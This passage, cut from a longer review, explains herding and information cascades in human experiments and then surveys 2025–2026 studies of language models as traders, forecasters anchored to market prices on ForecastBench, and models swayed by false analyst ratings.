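Park and Sgroi's students were similarly reluctant. The theory called for people with an ambiguous signal to switch sides and join the crowd on 109 occasions, and they did so on 20 (18%). The figure rises to 31% if keeping a share counts as a weak form of buying, which is reasonable because everyone started with one. On the 26 occasions when the theory called for betting against the crowd, people did so 62% of the time, or 77% by the looser count. One likely reason for the gap is that prices were often close to the maximum of 125 by the time herding became the right choice, so there was little to gain.

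The signals had some of the predicted effect. Traders whose signal pointed to both extremes were 5.8 percentage points more likely to herd than those with other kinds of signal. A signal pointing to the middle value raised the chance of a contrarian trade by 34 percentage points.

### Do people copy too little?

Outside markets with a moving price, people usually err by copying others too rarely. In a 2010 meta-study, Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many cascade experiments. He asked which choice would have earned the most given how the other participants actually behaved, rather than assuming that everyone reasons perfectly. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), he found that people followed their own signals more often than was profitable.

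Later work qualified that result but did not overturn it. In 2013, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel added data, changed the method and found a smaller bias. In 2022, De Filippis and colleagues found that people gave their own signals too much weight only when those signals conflicted with what others had done, which is the situation in which a cascade would start.

This seems to contradict the market experiments, where people used their own signals too little. Drehmann and colleagues found both patterns in one study. In groups without prices, people should have followed their own signals about 60% of the time, but they did so 75% of the time. With a moving price, they should always have followed them, but did so between 54% and 70% of the time. A simple explanation is that people give their own signal a fairly steady weight with or without prices, so they rely on it too much when the crowd's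 choices contain useful information and too little when the price already accounts for those choices.

Agranov and colleagues tested whether imitation helps when people can change their minds. They recruited 606 participants, most of whom played in groups of four or eight. Each group had to guess whether the balls in an urn were 60% red and 40% green or the reverse. Everyone guessed 20 times and saw a new ball after each guess.

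In some groups, people saw every ball that anyone drew. In others, they also saw everyone's past guesses. People who could see the guesses were correct more often, even though the guesses contained no extra information about the urn. They relied on other people's guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, which is when counting is hardest and a second opinion is most useful.

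People also did better when they saw others' guesses but only their own balls than when they saw nothing from anyone else, so they learned something from the guesses about what others had seen. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four when people saw only each other's guesses and their own balls. Larger groups did do better when everyone could see all the balls.

Imitation can still do harm when people misjudge where the choices come from. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people chose at the same time, then another four, and so on. The second four had all seen the first four's choices, so a person in the third group who treats all eight choices as separate evidence counts the first four several times. The pension fund analyst who counts the market price twice makes the same error. Correct reasoning sometimes required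 going against earlier choices, but participants rarely did so. On average, they would have done better by ignoring everyone else.

### Copying to protect a reputation

In a cascade, other people's choices matter only for the information they contain. People also have a reason to copy when their reward depends on what others do. Drehmann and colleagues give the example of bank runs, where a depositor who waits while others withdraw may lose her savings. Another example is analysts and fund managers who worry about their careers. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published the standard model of this *reputational herding* in 1990, though Bizer and Spiwoks, in *Gregarious Analysts*, trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes in 1936.

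The key assumption is that good analysts tend to agree because they are all picking up the same truth, whereas bad analysts are picking up noise. A simplified example shows how much follows from it. Suppose half of all analysts are good. All the good ones see the same evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and the rest might as well toss a coin. Two analysts make forecasts in turn. Their employer takes both at face value, waits for the outcome and then works out how likely the second analyst is to be good:

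- Both were right: 64%
- Both were wrong: 53%
- Only the second was right: 47%
- Only the second was wrong: 20%

The second analyst looks better when she and her colleague are both wrong than when she alone is right. Agreeing is her best choice whatever happens, so she repeats the first forecast even if her own evidence contradicts it. A shrewder employer would realise that she is copying and learn nothing about her from the agreement, but would still never hear her evidence.

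A moving price does not remove this motive, because the analyst is not trying to make a trading profit. Price movements may even strengthen the motive. In the earlier example, the first trader's signal was worth 20 cents per contract, but after two purchases another favourable signal was worth only about 8 cents. An analyst therefore gives up less by ignoring what she knows as the price becomes more accurate, but she would still be harmed by being the only one who is wrong.

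### What each kind of herding requires

- *A cascade at a fixed price* requires people to choose in turn and to see earlier choices without the evidence behind them. They must have only a few options, so that a choice hides how confident the person was. Nobody's evidence can be strong enough to outweigh the crowd's, and a popular choice must not become more expensive.
- *Profitable herding at a moving price* requires traders to learn more from past trades than the market maker does, for instance because only they know that there is news. It stops once the price catches up.
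- *Switching sides to join the crowd*, as in Park and Sgroi's model, requires at least three possible outcomes and a signal that makes both extremes more likely. The trader keeps using her signal throughout.
- *Reputational herding* requires an audience that judges forecasters by comparing them and expects the good ones to agree. It can occur at any price, or with no price at all.
- *Herding by mistake* requires only that people give the crowd more weight than it deserves, for example by counting the same evidence several times. No price rule excludes it, but in the market experiments people more often made the opposite mistake.

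## Language models as traders in herding experiments

In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals, and they revised their paper in March 2026. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

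Each model played every trader in four groups of eight. As in the original experiment, a white signal indicated a value of 100 and a blue signal a value of 0, with 70% accuracy. Before every trade, the model received the current price, the list of earlier trades and that trader's own previous decisions and reasons. It chose an action for each signal and briefly explained both choices. All four models faced the same random draws. The 32 traders in a run were copies of one model, so the experiment compares 32 people with four models.

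Under the first set of rules, everyone is informed, the price adjusts fully to each trade, and traders should always follow their signals.

| Orders for the two possible signals | People | Average of models | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if good, sell if bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 37.1% | 97.7% | 38.3% |
| Follow one signal, abstain on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 11.3% | 45.3% | 0% | 61.3% |
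| Same trade for both signals | 19.0% | 9.4% | 17.7% | 17.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Abstain on both | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Sell if good, buy if bad | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the models followed both signals in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. When a model placed the same trade for both signals, it always traded against the crowd. The models differed widely, however, and Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed both signals less often than people did.

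Under the second set of rules, there is only a 15% chance of news, so the price moves slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. The models followed both signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for people. They never herded, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions.

Hansen and Lee also tried a version with the price fixed at 50, where a cascade should form once one side leads by two trades. The models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been the better choice in 38% of them.

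### Valuing the asset from one signal

The models' explanations suggest a simple cause: most of them left the other traders' orders out of the calculation.

In one session with uncertain news, the earlier trades were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 0.7 × 100 = 70 with a good signal, so it would buy, and at 0.3 × 100 = 30 with a bad signal, so it would sell.

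Those values would be right if nobody else had traded. But purchases led sales by three, and a trader with a signal knows that 95% of the others have signals too. By the formulas in the paper, each purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount:

- After the earlier trades: 2.26³, or about 11.5 to 1
- With a good signal as well: 11.5 × 0.7/0.3, or about 27 to 1, which makes the asset worth 96
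- With a bad signal instead: 11.5 × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.9 to 1, which makes it worth 83

Both values were above the price, so buying was the right choice regardless of the signal. The price had reached only 62 because the market maker gave each order a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader, and so multiplied the odds by 1.17 per purchase. Claude 3.7 estimated that selling on a bad signal would gain about 32, but it would have lost about 21 on average.

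The same mistake has quite different effects at different prices. A trader who always values the asset at 70 or 30 behaves as follows:

| Price | With a good signal | With a bad signal | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | Sell | Sell | Contrarian |
| Exactly 70 | No reason to trade | Sell | Follows one signal |
| Between 30 and 70 | Buy | Sell | Follows both signals |
| Exactly 30 | Buy | No reason to trade | Follows one signal |
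| Below 30 | Buy | Buy | Contrarian |

When every trader is informed, one purchase raises the price from 50 to 70 and a second raises it to 84.5. One model was ready to buy at 15.52 despite a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30. But the price had fallen that far because others had already sold, and another bad signal should have lowered the model's valuation to about 7.

With uncertain news, purchases must outnumber sales by six before the price passes 70, which is almost impossible in eight rounds, and a fixed price can never pass 70. A trader that ignores everyone else will therefore look contrarian in the first version but appear to follow its signal almost perfectly in the other two. The rise from 61% to 97% is probably due to prices moving more slowly rather than to better reasoning.

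The 61% figure is also less reliable than it looks. When Hansen and Lee ran ten groups instead of four, the models followed both signals in only 45% of decisions, almost exactly the human figure, and traded against the crowd in 20%. The models herded about as often when Hansen and Lee changed the models' randomness setting or pay, gave them the personality of a professional trader, or extended the sessions to 20 rounds.

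Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify all the explanations. In the version with uncertain news, the two Claude models calculated the asset's value from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, and Nova Pro did so in 66%. As they acknowledge, stated reasons can be misleading, but here the trades closely matched the reasons given.

Llama 3 rarely did this calculation. It treated a good signal as a reason to buy and a bad one as a reason to sell at almost any price. At a price of 84.48, for example, it would sell on a bad signal to get rid of "a potentially worthless asset". This rule is correct when everyone is informed, so Llama 3 came closest to the theory in that version. The rule is wrong when herding is profitable, but Llama 3 still followed it in every decision.

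### Telling the models when herding pays

A bank that deployed a trading model would probably try to correct such mistakes. To imitate this, whenever their formulas favoured herding, Hansen and Lee added an instruction to the prompt to buy (or sell) regardless of the model's signal.

With uncertain news, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded at six out of seven opportunities, and Claude 3.7 at about six in ten. Nova Pro never herded, even though the answer was in its prompt. It usually followed one signal and abstained on the other.

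The average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 lire, the experiment's currency. This comparison flatters herding for two reasons:

- Herding was the right choice in 82% of decisions in these runs, against 37% in the ordinary ones, so the models had many more chances to profit from it.
- The payoff formula counts every purchase as evidence of a good signal. That is reasonable when traders follow their signals, but a model that buys on instruction reveals nothing about its signal. The later traders' expected profits are therefore partly an illusion.

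The instructions raised the average payoff from 5.07 to 7.79 lire when the price was fixed. These runs show that most of the models could follow advice to herd, but they do not show that the models could work out when to herd.

Advice that helps each trader can also harm the market. Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 rounds, assuming that traders would make each kind of choice as often as they had in the experiment. When news was uncertain, models advised on when to herd usually brought the price closer to the asset's true value, with a median error of 0.04 against 0.19 for ordinary models. But in a few of their markets, the price ended near 0 when the asset was worth 100, or near 100 when it was worth 0, while the worst error among ordinary models was 4.57.

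The simulation probably makes the ordinary models look better than they are, because it has them buy on a good signal even at a price of 95. A model that never values the asset above 70 would sell at that price. A market of such models would get stuck near 70 even if the asset were worth 100.

### Swapping the colours

The colour of a signal should make no difference. Hansen and Lee first used green for good and red for bad, which hardly changed the results. When they reversed the colours, the models followed both signals in only 51% of decisions with uncertain news.

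The four models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of what its signal indicated in every decision, under all three sets of rules. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro made no mistakes when the news was uncertain, but Nova Pro became much more hesitant under the other two sets of rules.

With uncertain news, Llama 3 followed both signals only 3% of the time and chose the same trade for both in half of its decisions. Many of these trades went with the crowd, and 29% of its decisions counted as profitable herding, compared with 75% when the price was fixed. No other model herded much without instructions. But Llama 3's confusion would have looked like imitation to anyone who saw only its trades. Its explanations suggest that it still took green for good news even though it could restate the instructions correctly, so it often favored buying on either signal.

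### Prediction markets in which traders must learn from each other

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested learning from trades more directly. Three AI agents traded a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on whether sales had gone well in countries A, B and C, with a 50% chance in each. The agents took turns for three, six or nine rounds, and an automated market maker accepted every trade. The prompt listed how various trades would change the price, so the agents did not have to calculate it.

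Between them, the three agents always had enough information to know the answer. In theory, rational traders would always push the price all the way to it. Galanis used four levels of difficulty:

- *Easy:* Each agent knows about one country. The answer is yes if at least two did well, and all three did.
- *Medium:* Each agent knows about one country. The answer is yes only if all three did well, but C did not.
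- *Hard:* This has the same rule as the medium level, but all three did well.
- *Very hard:* Each agent knows about two countries. The answer is yes only if exactly two did well. All three did, so the answer is no.

Suppose each agent moves the price to its own estimate. At the hard level, the first agent has only the information that A did well, and it sets the price at 0.25. The second infers from the price that A did well, combines this with its own good news about B, and raises the price to 0.5. The third has information about C and can raise the price to 1.

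The very hard level requires the agents to learn from a price that does not move. The first agent knows that B and C did well but not whether A did, so it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both done badly, it would have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. The other agents can therefore rule out that B and C both did badly.

The second agent knows that A and C did well but not whether B did, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had done badly, the second agent would have been certain of the answer:

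- If A did well, B must have done well too, because B and C did not both do badly. That makes exactly two, so the answer would be yes.
- If A did badly, at most one country did well, so the answer would be no.

Because the second agent did not move the price, the third can conclude that C did well. It already knows that A and B did well, so it can move the price to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The median price of the right answer was almost 1 at the easy and medium levels, 0.73 at the hard level and 0.5 at the very hard one, which is no better than chance.

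These agents did learn something from each other. Using only its own information, the third agent would have priced a yes at 0.75 at the easy level and 0.25 at the hard level, so the market usually reflected much more than that agent knew. The medium level provides little evidence about learning, because the third agent knows the answer from the start.

Some of the success at the hard level may have been luck. The weaker models pushed the price of a yes to about 0.75 at both the hard and very hard levels, but this was the right direction only at the hard level. Galanis used only one combination of outcomes at each level, so a model that tended to buy yes regardless of the evidence could appear to have inferred the answer.

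In half of the markets, the agents could post public comments, so they could have told each other what they knew. Allowing comments did not significantly improve accuracy. Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which agents received a summary of what had happened in the earlier ones, and this did not significantly improve accuracy either. The very hard level is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when he asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading.

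Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in another 576 markets. The final price came within 0.1 of the right answer in 81% of markets at the easy level, up from 69%, and in every market at the medium level. At the hard level it did so in 51%, compared with 44% for the four most capable teams from January. There was no such progress at the very hard level:

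| Final price at the very hard level | All 12 January teams | Four most capable January teams | Four April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the right answer | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 away from the right answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Where weaker models made confident errors, more capable models set prices near 0.5. The best January teams had already made most of this change, so it did not depend on the newest models. The third agent would also choose 0.5 if it ignored everyone else's trades, much as Hansen and Lee's models did. Choosing 0.5 protects a trader from large losses, but someone who consults the market for a forecast learns nothing from that price.

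People might not have done better. Galanis did not test people, but he cites earlier experiments in which most participants managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

### Bubbles without private information

In a third group of experiments, everyone knows what an asset pays and nobody has a private signal, so traders can follow a trend but cannot herd in the strict sense. Groups of people often produce bubbles by following trends.

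Early results suggested that language models would not inherit the failures of herding. Henning and colleagues (2025) found that models priced the asset they traded near its true value, and Galanis calls their traders "textbook-rational". Two papers from April 2026 show that the result depends heavily on the model.

In each market in *Dissecting AI Trading*, 20 copies of one model traded a share for 20 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. Averaged over all the markets, the price rose above 14 and later fell back. But DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost exactly right, while the older Llama 3.1 70B was typically off by about 11 (a mean squared error of 114).

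Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60 over 50 periods. The forecasts themselves determined the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone expects a price of 60, the price is 60, and if everyone expects 200, it is about 193, so a mistaken forecast that everyone shares largely comes true. In the original experiment, five of six groups of people produced bubbles. Of 15 language models, five produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three periods. Three others kept the price at or near 60. The remaining seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were systematically biased.

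More reasoning did not always reduce bubbles. Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, produced bubbles when it reasoned before answering and none when the researchers turned reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from moderately capable models, which can project an accelerating trend but cannot settle on the asset's true value.

The two papers also report different results for individual models. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst in *Dissecting AI Trading*, typically missing the share's value of 14 by about 10. In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, it never produced a bubble and overpriced the asset by 26% on average. Part of the difference comes from how Saxena and colleagues define a bubble, since a price of 24 for a share worth 14 would not count as one. The tasks also differ, since one involves buying and selling and the other only forecasting. A model's record in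 one artificial market is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

Markets with several kinds of model were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues ran the same market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the models had produced bubbles on their own, but about half the runs produced one, some after a long calm period. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, pairing an accurate model with a bubble-prone one often reduced mispricing, but in some pairings the mispricing stayed about as bad as with the bubble-prone model alone.

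Saxena and colleagues then placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. In markets made up only of their own copies, both models had stayed at or near the true value of 60. Here they also started at 60 but soon began following the trend. This was sensible because the experiment rewarded accurate price forecasts and paid nothing for errors above 7. If five traders forecast 600 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 489, so the sixth trader earns nothing despite being right about the asset's value.

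Gemini 3 Flash adapted better than GPT-5 Mini. Its explanations included attempts to predict the other traders' forecasts, and it earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the market's swings worse, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them.

### Resistance to herding or failure to learn

Hansen and Lee describe their models as "averse to herding", which fits Nova Pro. Even when the prompt told it to herd, it never did so with uncertain news, and with a fixed price it herded in only about a quarter of the cases where it could. For the two Claude models, a failure to learn from others explains more of the behavior. A trader who understood the price but disliked following crowds would still buy on a good signal at 84.5, because the price already reflects the earlier purchases and the signal adds further good news. A trader who ignored the earlier purchases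 would value the asset at 70 and sell, as the Claude models often did.

When the rules changed so that herding could be profitable, the London professionals traded against the crowd much less often and herded slightly more. The Claude models applied the same calculation under both sets of rules, and their trades changed only because prices moved less. Llama 3 followed its signal at nearly every price, so its trades don't show whether it responded to the change in rules.

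The lack of herding in these older models is therefore not a dependable safeguard. The 2026 experiments show that newer models can learn from other traders when the inference is short, or when repeated losses show that their approach is failing. Whether this makes them herd depends on the market. If Hansen and Lee repeated their experiment with current models, a model that had learned to interpret other traders' trades would stop selling at 84.5 on a good signal and start buying at 62 on a bad one.

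## Language models shown a market price or an analysts' consensus

The trading models in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly ignored what other traders had done. By contrast, forecasting models whose prompt contains a market price often answer with that price or a number very close to it. This is market imitation or anchoring rather than herding, because the models usually have no private signal to disregard, and it can be sensible.

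### Which forecasters see a price on ForecastBench

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the original design, and Bastani and colleagues describe a revised version from October 2025.

The benchmark publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

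The institute builds each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people. It records the market price on that day and calls it the "freeze value". AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, but the price that comes with them is about ten days old.

Whether a model is shown this price depends on the leaderboard. The Baseline leaderboard is for plain models without tools, and their prompts contain no market prices. The Tournament leaderboard allows any tools or methods. The institute includes the price in the prompts for its own entries there, while outside teams can use it, ignore it or look up a more recent one.

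Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters also had market prices. The question set they received in July 2024 included a price for each of its 90 market questions, and some superforecasters used these prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

ForecastBench's original scoring rules also favoured forecasts close to the market. Many questions take months or years to resolve, and until then the benchmark scored a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the previous day. A model that repeated the old price would therefore score almost perfectly whenever the price had barely moved. If a model left a market question blank, the benchmark filled in the crowd's forecast.

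In the first results, seeing the price improved the Brier score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, from 0.133 to 0.107 on market questions. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 either way. Even with the price, it did worse on market questions than ordinary people (0.089) and superforecasters (0.074).

### GPT-4.5 and the price in its prompt

In October 2025, the model with the best score on market questions was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. Several newer models were on the same leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied:

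- Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.
- It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.
- The median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

The correlation is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. A model that moved every price halfway towards 50% would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though it changed most prices a great deal. The exact matches and the tiny gap are harder to explain without copying. But they also need care, because Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A model that had never seen the price might still give a Mars landing by 2030 a 1% or 2% chance.

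Copying the market price hid some of the models' progress, because weaker and stronger models that copy it get the same good score. On market questions, the best Tournament scores were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year. Without the price, the best scores were improving by 0.036 points a year, more than twice as fast.

GPT-4.5 was copying a market price from ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues note that a model could do better by looking up the current price.

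### What copying the price would score

To judge how much a forecaster adds to the market price, we need to know how the price would score by itself. Dominus calculated that score in August 2026 from 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, and published the code.

ForecastBench now reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Forecasters answer different questions, so the benchmark first adjusts for difficulty. On Tournament market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds the market's average Brier score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August. The market's score is based on its price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecaster who submitted that price every time would score 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3.

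The price in the prompts was ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher. A forecaster who submitted it unchanged would score 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| The ten-day-old price, unchanged | 70.9 |
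| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from a natural experiment in which the institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 comparisons, typically by about 16 points.

Without the price, these models barely beat the 50 points they would get by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who knows so little about a question should accept a good price almost entirely. The models moved a long way towards the price, but still scored nearly three points less than if they had simply copied it.

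More information does not necessarily solve this problem. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested agents on 200 resolved market questions, using search tools that filtered out later news. Each agent saw the market price, searched the web for up to ten steps and gave a probability. Murphy averaged five attempts. The price alone scored 81.5 on these questions, which were easier than the ones in the table above.

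| Model | Ordinary search agent | Agent that also keeps a running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

All three ordinary agents scored worse than the market price they had started from, so their research seems to have made their forecasts worse overall. The two Gemini models scored better than the price when they had to keep a probability and a written list of evidence for and against, and update both after each search, but GPT-5.4 did not benefit from this procedure.

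In the main comparison, Murphy's best system scored 2.3 points above the market price, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 points below it, and a system called Foresight-32B scored 0.6 points below it. None of these differences was statistically significant. With so few questions, even a 5.1-point lead on half of them was not significant, so a modest but useful skill could easily have gone undetected.

### Did anyone beat the price?

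Dominus's larger dataset gives a stronger test. In it, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did better. However, the comparison is harsher than Dominus's summary suggests, because the summary refers to the price that forecasters "were shown" but the test uses the price on the due date. A model that perfectly copied the price in its prompt would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price on average, and with enough questions it would also count as significantly worse than the market. Measured against the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a model that copied that price. This count is fairer, although it does not allow for luck.

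Two forecasters came close to passing the test. Before the correction, the *p*-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference point since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because of its high rank on the same leaderboard. When the top entry is picked out of hundreds and then tested alone, its low *p*-value may reflect luck rather than skill.

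Many entries closely resemble the market. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99. Red-lizard, an anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, was within half a point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

Dominus warns that this resemblance does not prove copying. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so a forecast close to the due-date price could come from the old price, a live price or separate research that reached the same answer. The institute's paired runs, which outside entries lack, are better evidence because they differ only in whether the prompt includes the price.

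### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

The price also matters for the claim that AI systems now forecast as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 finding of parity on *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not rule out a difference. The institute acknowledges that the margins of error overlap substantially and describes the results as closer to parity than to AI superiority.

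Besides the age of the human forecasts, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in people staying ahead, objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although research has found that they do better in teams. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days and, about halfway through, let them see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions. Still, only about eight people answered each question on average. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, Good Judgment says that even its basic projects typically use at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives.

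Good Judgment also argues that some market questions require little judgment. Its examples include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can settle with a sports database. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, so this objection makes Cassi's lead on them less significant.

The most relevant objection is that the institute did not say whether the leading systems were still copying prices. Dominus's figures partly address this. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copier line and 4.3 points above what the due-date price would have scored, so if the lead is real, copying alone cannot explain its result. The superforecasters, who finished 4.7 points above the copier line, also started from a price, so the machines were not the only ones with that advantage.

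Comparing the published scores over time can be misleading. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August, they trailed 75.6 to 76.6. Their forecasts had not changed, but their score fell because the questions that resolved in the meantime were harder for markets, which lowers every score on the index. This does not explain why the superforecasters lost the lead, because by Dominus's figures Cassi's new system would have scored about 81.5 on April's scale.

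Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system again only matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. But if the true chance had been 92%, someone who said 100% would have looked better than the market 92% of the time, so this one success is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment.

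The company's second example, from 2023, better illustrates the danger of copying the market. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, traders in the futures markets became much more confident that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. A system that copied the market would have repeated its overreaction.

Good Judgment also wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest. The margin was large in several earlier seasons, but the lead Wilson reports shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, before the summer's near-tie. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute in November, treats parity on ordinary forecasting questions as settled, but notes that questions such as "if A happens, how likely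 is B?" remain harder for AI.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The round would be more informative if some of the people and some of the models answered without seeing the price. Comparing forecasts made with and without the price would show how much the people and the models each depend on it.

### Changing the rating in an analyst's report

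ForecastBench supplies real market prices, which are usually good forecasts, so a model that copies them does well. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how models respond when the opinion in the prompt is false.

They collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies from Yahoo Finance. Each report has about 4,000 tokens (chunks of text, typically a little shorter than a word), and its first sentence gives the analyst's rating of the shares as bullish, neutral or bearish. The researchers made three versions of each report:

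- the original
- one without the first sentence
- one in which the first sentence gave a different, false rating

Everything after the first sentence stayed the same. The prompt told the model to act as an investor, analyse the report logically and give its own rating with reasons. The results tables cover 19 models, including these six:

| Model | Matched the analyst, rating removed | Matched the analyst, true rating shown | Followed a false rating |
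|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

Most of the agreement in the first column came from models reading the analyst's arguments and reaching the same conclusion, not from copying a rating, although Hu and Zhao call the percentages "herding scores". Since 72% of the ratings were bullish, a model that always answered "bullish" would also have matched the analyst 72% of the time.

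The false ratings provide much clearer evidence. Without a rating, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the analyst in only 10.5% of reports, so it could have reached the false rating on its own in at most 10.5% of them. It followed the false rating in 48.8% of cases, so changing one sentence swayed it in at least 38% of reports. The same calculation gives at least 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The 19 models followed false ratings 38% of the time on average, though the paper's text gives a figure of about 30%.

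Model size did not reliably predict how often a model followed false ratings. The small Gemma 7B followed them no more often than chance, while Mistral 7B, about the same size, followed 60% of them. Showing Gemma the true rating still raised its agreement with the analyst by ten points, so it may have used the rating only when the rest of the report supported it, which would be sensible.

Following the false rating was sometimes reasonable given the information the model had. The prompt included no warning that the rating might be false, and an analyst may know things that are not in the report. But the arguments in the report had led the analyst to a different rating, so a careful reader would often have noticed that something was wrong.

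Hu and Zhao also tested whether relying on analysts made the models' ratings less accurate. They labelled each share bullish, neutral or bearish according to its later returns. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and nearly all the models were right about as often when the prompt included the analysts' true rating. Without that rating, the four commercial models improved by less than one percentage point, while several small open models fell to about 27%. Also removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words made most models more accurate, and the best reached 37.7%.

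Because 40% of the shares counted as neutral, rating every share "neutral" would have been more accurate than the analysts or any of the models, which makes these gains less impressive. The experiment shows that a stated rating can override the text that follows it, but it provides little evidence about whether independence leads to better investments.

### Adjusting the analysts' consensus

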